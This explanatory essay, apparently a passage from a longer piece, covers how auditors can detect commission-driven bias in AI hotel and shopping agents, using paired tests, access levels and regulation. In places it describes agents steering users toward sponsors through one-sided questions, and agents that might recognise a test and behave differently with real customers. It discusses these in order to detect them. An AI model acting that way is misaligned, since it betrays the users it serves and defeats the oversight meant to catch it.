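An international consensus on AI safety, published in Singapore in 2026 with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a principle of auditability. Authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a task and afterwards. Developers should log the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced it, and should let users inspect what it did for them. The principle is non-binding guidance, and an agent could satisfy it while favouring sponsors, as long as the logs recorded that favouritism.

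Article 12 of the EU AI Act is binding but covers fewer systems. It requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. The requirement takes effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I, such as medical devices. A hotel-booking agent would probably fall outside both annexes. Zhao points out that even for the systems it covers, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

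### Switching hotel C's payment on and off

Records may show that the agent booked the wrong hotel without showing why. An auditor can find the cause with a paired test, running the same request twice with one thing changed. To test the effect of a commission, the auditor sends the thrifty traveller's request with the same hotels, prices and descriptions each time. In one run C pays the operator $19.50 per booking, and in the other it pays nothing.

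The two arms should otherwise match. The auditor should shuffle the hotels the same way in both, start each run with no memory of earlier ones, and alternate between the arms so that a software update affects both equally. Buecheler and colleagues also balanced their 113,472 trials with sales claims. Each product in a pair carried the claim equally often, and the product with the claim came first in exactly half the trials.

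One run with the payment and one without can't prove whether the payment affects the agent's choice. Suppose the agent books C in 20% of runs without the payment and 25% with it. The 20% are mistakes, since B suits this traveller better, and only the extra 5 percentage points are due to the payment. If the auditor runs each version once, the two results will agree 65% of the time. The agent will book C only when C pays 20% of the time, which looks like bias, and only when C doesn't pay 15% of the time. An agent that ignored payments and always had a 20% chance of booking C would still appear biased in this way 16% of the time.

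The standard formula for the number of runs needed is:

runs per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the agent's chances of booking C without and with the payment. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an unbiased agent would fail the test one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would catch an agent with this much bias four times in five. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 runs per arm. Detecting a rise to 30% would take about 290 runs per arm, and detecting a rise to 21% would take more than 25,000.

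Suppose the agent books C in 218 of 1,090 runs without the payment and 272 of 1,090 with it. The difference is 5 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 1.5 to 8.5. Only the payment differed between the two sets of runs, so it very probably caused the increase.

The agent may still be biased even if the difference isn't significant, because this test would miss a one-point rise about nine times in ten. Over a million similar bookings, that rise would bring the operator 10,000 extra commissions, worth $195,000. The auditor also has to choose hotel C before seeing the results, because testing 20 hotels and reporting the most suspicious one would often make an honest operator look guilty.

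The choice of traveller also matters. An agent might book C for the hurried traveller almost every time in both arms, and the test would then miss even a large bonus the operator had given C. Buecheler and colleagues had this problem. Six of their conditions won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, yet their effects were worth from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price.

An auditor can avoid the ceiling by varying C's price. Under the thrifty traveller's weights, B and C are equally good when C costs $182.50. Suppose the agent is equally likely to book either hotel at that price without the payment, but with the payment this happens when C costs $190. The payment's influence is then worth $7.50 a booking.

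The test can miss bias if the operator has already trained its model to favour hotels that used to pay, because switching off C's payment today may then change nothing. Outsiders also can't switch a real commission on or off, but they can change what the agent sees in a mock shop, as the ACES researchers did with product positions, or build two versions of a marketplace with identical products, as Li and colleagues did. Such tests show how a model responds to placement or wording, but not what a particular operator does with its commissions.

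### Patterns that no single user can see

A traveller who gets hotel C can see that it is quiet, near the venue and under $200, as she asked. In the invented test, about one in five bookings at C happened only because of the payment. Nobody could tell which ones, because a steered booking looks the same as an ordinary mistake, but the 54 extra bookings show up in the total.

Li found a similar result with the one-sided questions that raised sponsored choices from 40% to 70%. A second model reviewed 20 of the conversations and judged every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, although five of the shoppers had ended up with a clearly worse product. When the same model checked whether the question had covered the main trade-off between the products, all 20 conversations failed. An auditor who reads individual records should therefore check what the agent asked as well as whether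 its choice fits the answer.

In real bookings, the auditor has no comparison group. If hotel C gets 25% of bookings, it may just be a good hotel. A rise right after C starts paying would be more suspicious, but C might have cut its price the same week. Measuring deployed agents shows what users get, but a paired test is better at finding the cause.

Several studies have measured deployed systems from the outside, including the census of tool servers that counted ads for agents. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 product questions that people had put to chatbots, three times each. On average, only 17.8% of the products ChatGPT named across two answers to the same question appeared in both, compared with 28.7% for Gemini and 42.1% for AI Overviews. The true overlaps are somewhat higher because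 the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products, but a single answer is still poor evidence of what ChatGPT recommends.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also sent each question through the API, which developers use to connect their own software to a model. Auditors often prefer an API because it is easier to control, but testing through it may miss what consumers see. When ChatGPT's website and API answered the same question, they shared only 12.0% of their cited domains, compared with 26.0% when the website answered twice. Gemini showed a similar gap. The researchers couldn't confirm that the website and the API used the same model, but an auditor usually can't either.

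Outsiders can also measure what people do after receiving advice. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later browsing at 20 large online retailers. Among shoppers who hadn't visited the store in the past week, visits to the product the assistant had named rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers within a day. Iannelli and Ai, who work for Scrunch AI, propose this measure for evaluating shopping assistants. It measures influence well, but it is a poor test of faithfulness because people also follow persuasive advice that serves a sponsor.

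### Knowing what the user wanted

An agent can pass a paired test without being faithful, so the auditor also needs a standard for what the traveller wanted. The auditor could recruit travellers, record how much each feature of a trip matters to them before the search, and compare each booking with those answers. This works best for people who already know roughly what they want. The auditor could first describe the options in neutral terms to those who don't, and should leave out anyone who still can't decide.

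Recruiting people is expensive, so researchers often use a language model to simulate the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who tended to volunteer information and rarely pushed back. An agent has little room to steer a simulated traveller who says she values her time at $1.25 a minute, but few real travellers would state such a figure.

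The study also casts doubt on automatic scoring. People judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures, and failed or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user.

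A simulated user can also be biased towards one agent, and the usual checks may miss this. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users. One fault made the user excuse a chosen agent's errors and accept imperfect work from it. Four existing sets of checks caught at most six of the faults, and none caught the favouritism. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but they had designed both the faults and the checks.

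The best approach is probably to follow the customer-service study and use simulated users to compare agents broadly, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the agents' ranking changes, the auditor should trust the ranking from the tests with people. Simulated users are also less of a problem in a paired test, because the same simulated user appears in both arms and many of its unrealistic habits affect both equally.

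### What outside testers cannot see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. Each would let an auditor do something different with the hotel agent.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to the auditor's requests | Change the request and see whether the booking changes |
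| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs | See how close the agent came to booking B |
| White-box | The whole model, including its internal values and the ability to retrain it | Look for signs that the model is tracking which hotels pay |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and details of how the company uses the model | Read the system prompt and the commission records |

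An auditor with only black-box access can't see the system prompt or the payments, or test the search tool separately from the model. Casper and colleagues add that testing can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every possible request.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends black-box testing, arguing that auditors need at least this level of access because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. This argument is strong because an agent may favour sponsors even when its system prompt instructs it to serve only the user.

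An audit of commissions would benefit most from adding outside-the-box access, which lets the auditor see material such as the system prompt and a list of payments. This material is much easier to interpret than a model's internal values, and sharing it doesn't risk leaking the model. Operators will object that their contracts are confidential, but Casper and colleagues point out that financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality agreements. They add that AI auditors could work on the company's premises or run their tests remotely without copying the model.

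### Results that expire and tests that operators can learn

An audit describes the agent as it was on the day of the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that findings can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw the finding when those conditions change. For the hotel agent, the conditions might be the model version, the system prompt, the search tool and the list of commissions. A change to any of them would trigger a new paired test, and automatic monitoring could look for sudden shifts between tests. An outsider may not know when an operator has changed its prompt, so this arrangement works only if the operator has to report changes.

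Repeating a test may not cost much. Kaltenpoth and colleagues measured a cost of about a tenth of a cent per shopping trip for decision models, and at that rate 2,180 runs would cost around $2. Agents built on language models would cost more, especially if they searched many pages.

An operator that has seen a test can also train its agent to pass it. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the test cases can correct the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying problem. Buecheler and colleagues published their prompts, product descriptions and code so that others could repeat the audit, but an operator could train its agent on the same material.

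The auditor can publish the method but keep the test cases secret, generating new hotels, prices and travellers for each audit. If the operator then trains its agent to ignore commissions in every case it can think of, the audit has achieved its purpose. However, an agent might recognise the test and behave differently with real customers. Auditors can make the test harder to recognise by using ordinary accounts and giving no warning, and they may detect different behaviour by comparing the results with real bookings.

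### Who could do the auditing

The operator is in the best position to run the payment test because it can switch commissions on and off, has the logs, and knows when it has changed the agent. But it also has the most to lose from a bad result. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent auditors who disclose their financial ties, can't move straight between auditing and industry jobs, and work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so even an independent audit still relies partly on what the operator chooses to show.

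Regulators can compel companies to open their records. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that this was a first for an AI chatbot. According to Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT will need an independent audit every year, and OpenAI will have to respond to the auditor's recommendations.

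*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation will also let vetted researchers request internal data and require OpenAI to publish a repository of its ads. These duties apply from January 2027. However, they concern risks to society as a whole, so an audit could satisfy them without testing whether any recommendation suited its user. How far these duties extend beyond ChatGPT's search function is also unsettled. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, which a company that only books hotels is unlikely to reach.

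User groups can't see commissions, but they can collect what their members asked for, which hotels the agent showed them and which it booked. Members would only have to confirm a few preference weights, not hand over their emails. To detect a rise from 20% to 25% in hotel C's share of bookings, a group would need roughly 1,090 comparable bookings from before the hotel began paying commission and another 1,090 from after. A large consumer organisation could collect that many for a popular agent, but not for one hotel in a small town.

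The most credible audit would combine these efforts. The operator would run the payment test, while an independent auditor chose the travellers, set the decision rule and repeated some of the runs. A user group would separately track its members' real bookings. If the operator's test found no effect but members' bookings of C rose sharply when C started paying, a regulator would have good reason to demand the system prompt and the commission records.
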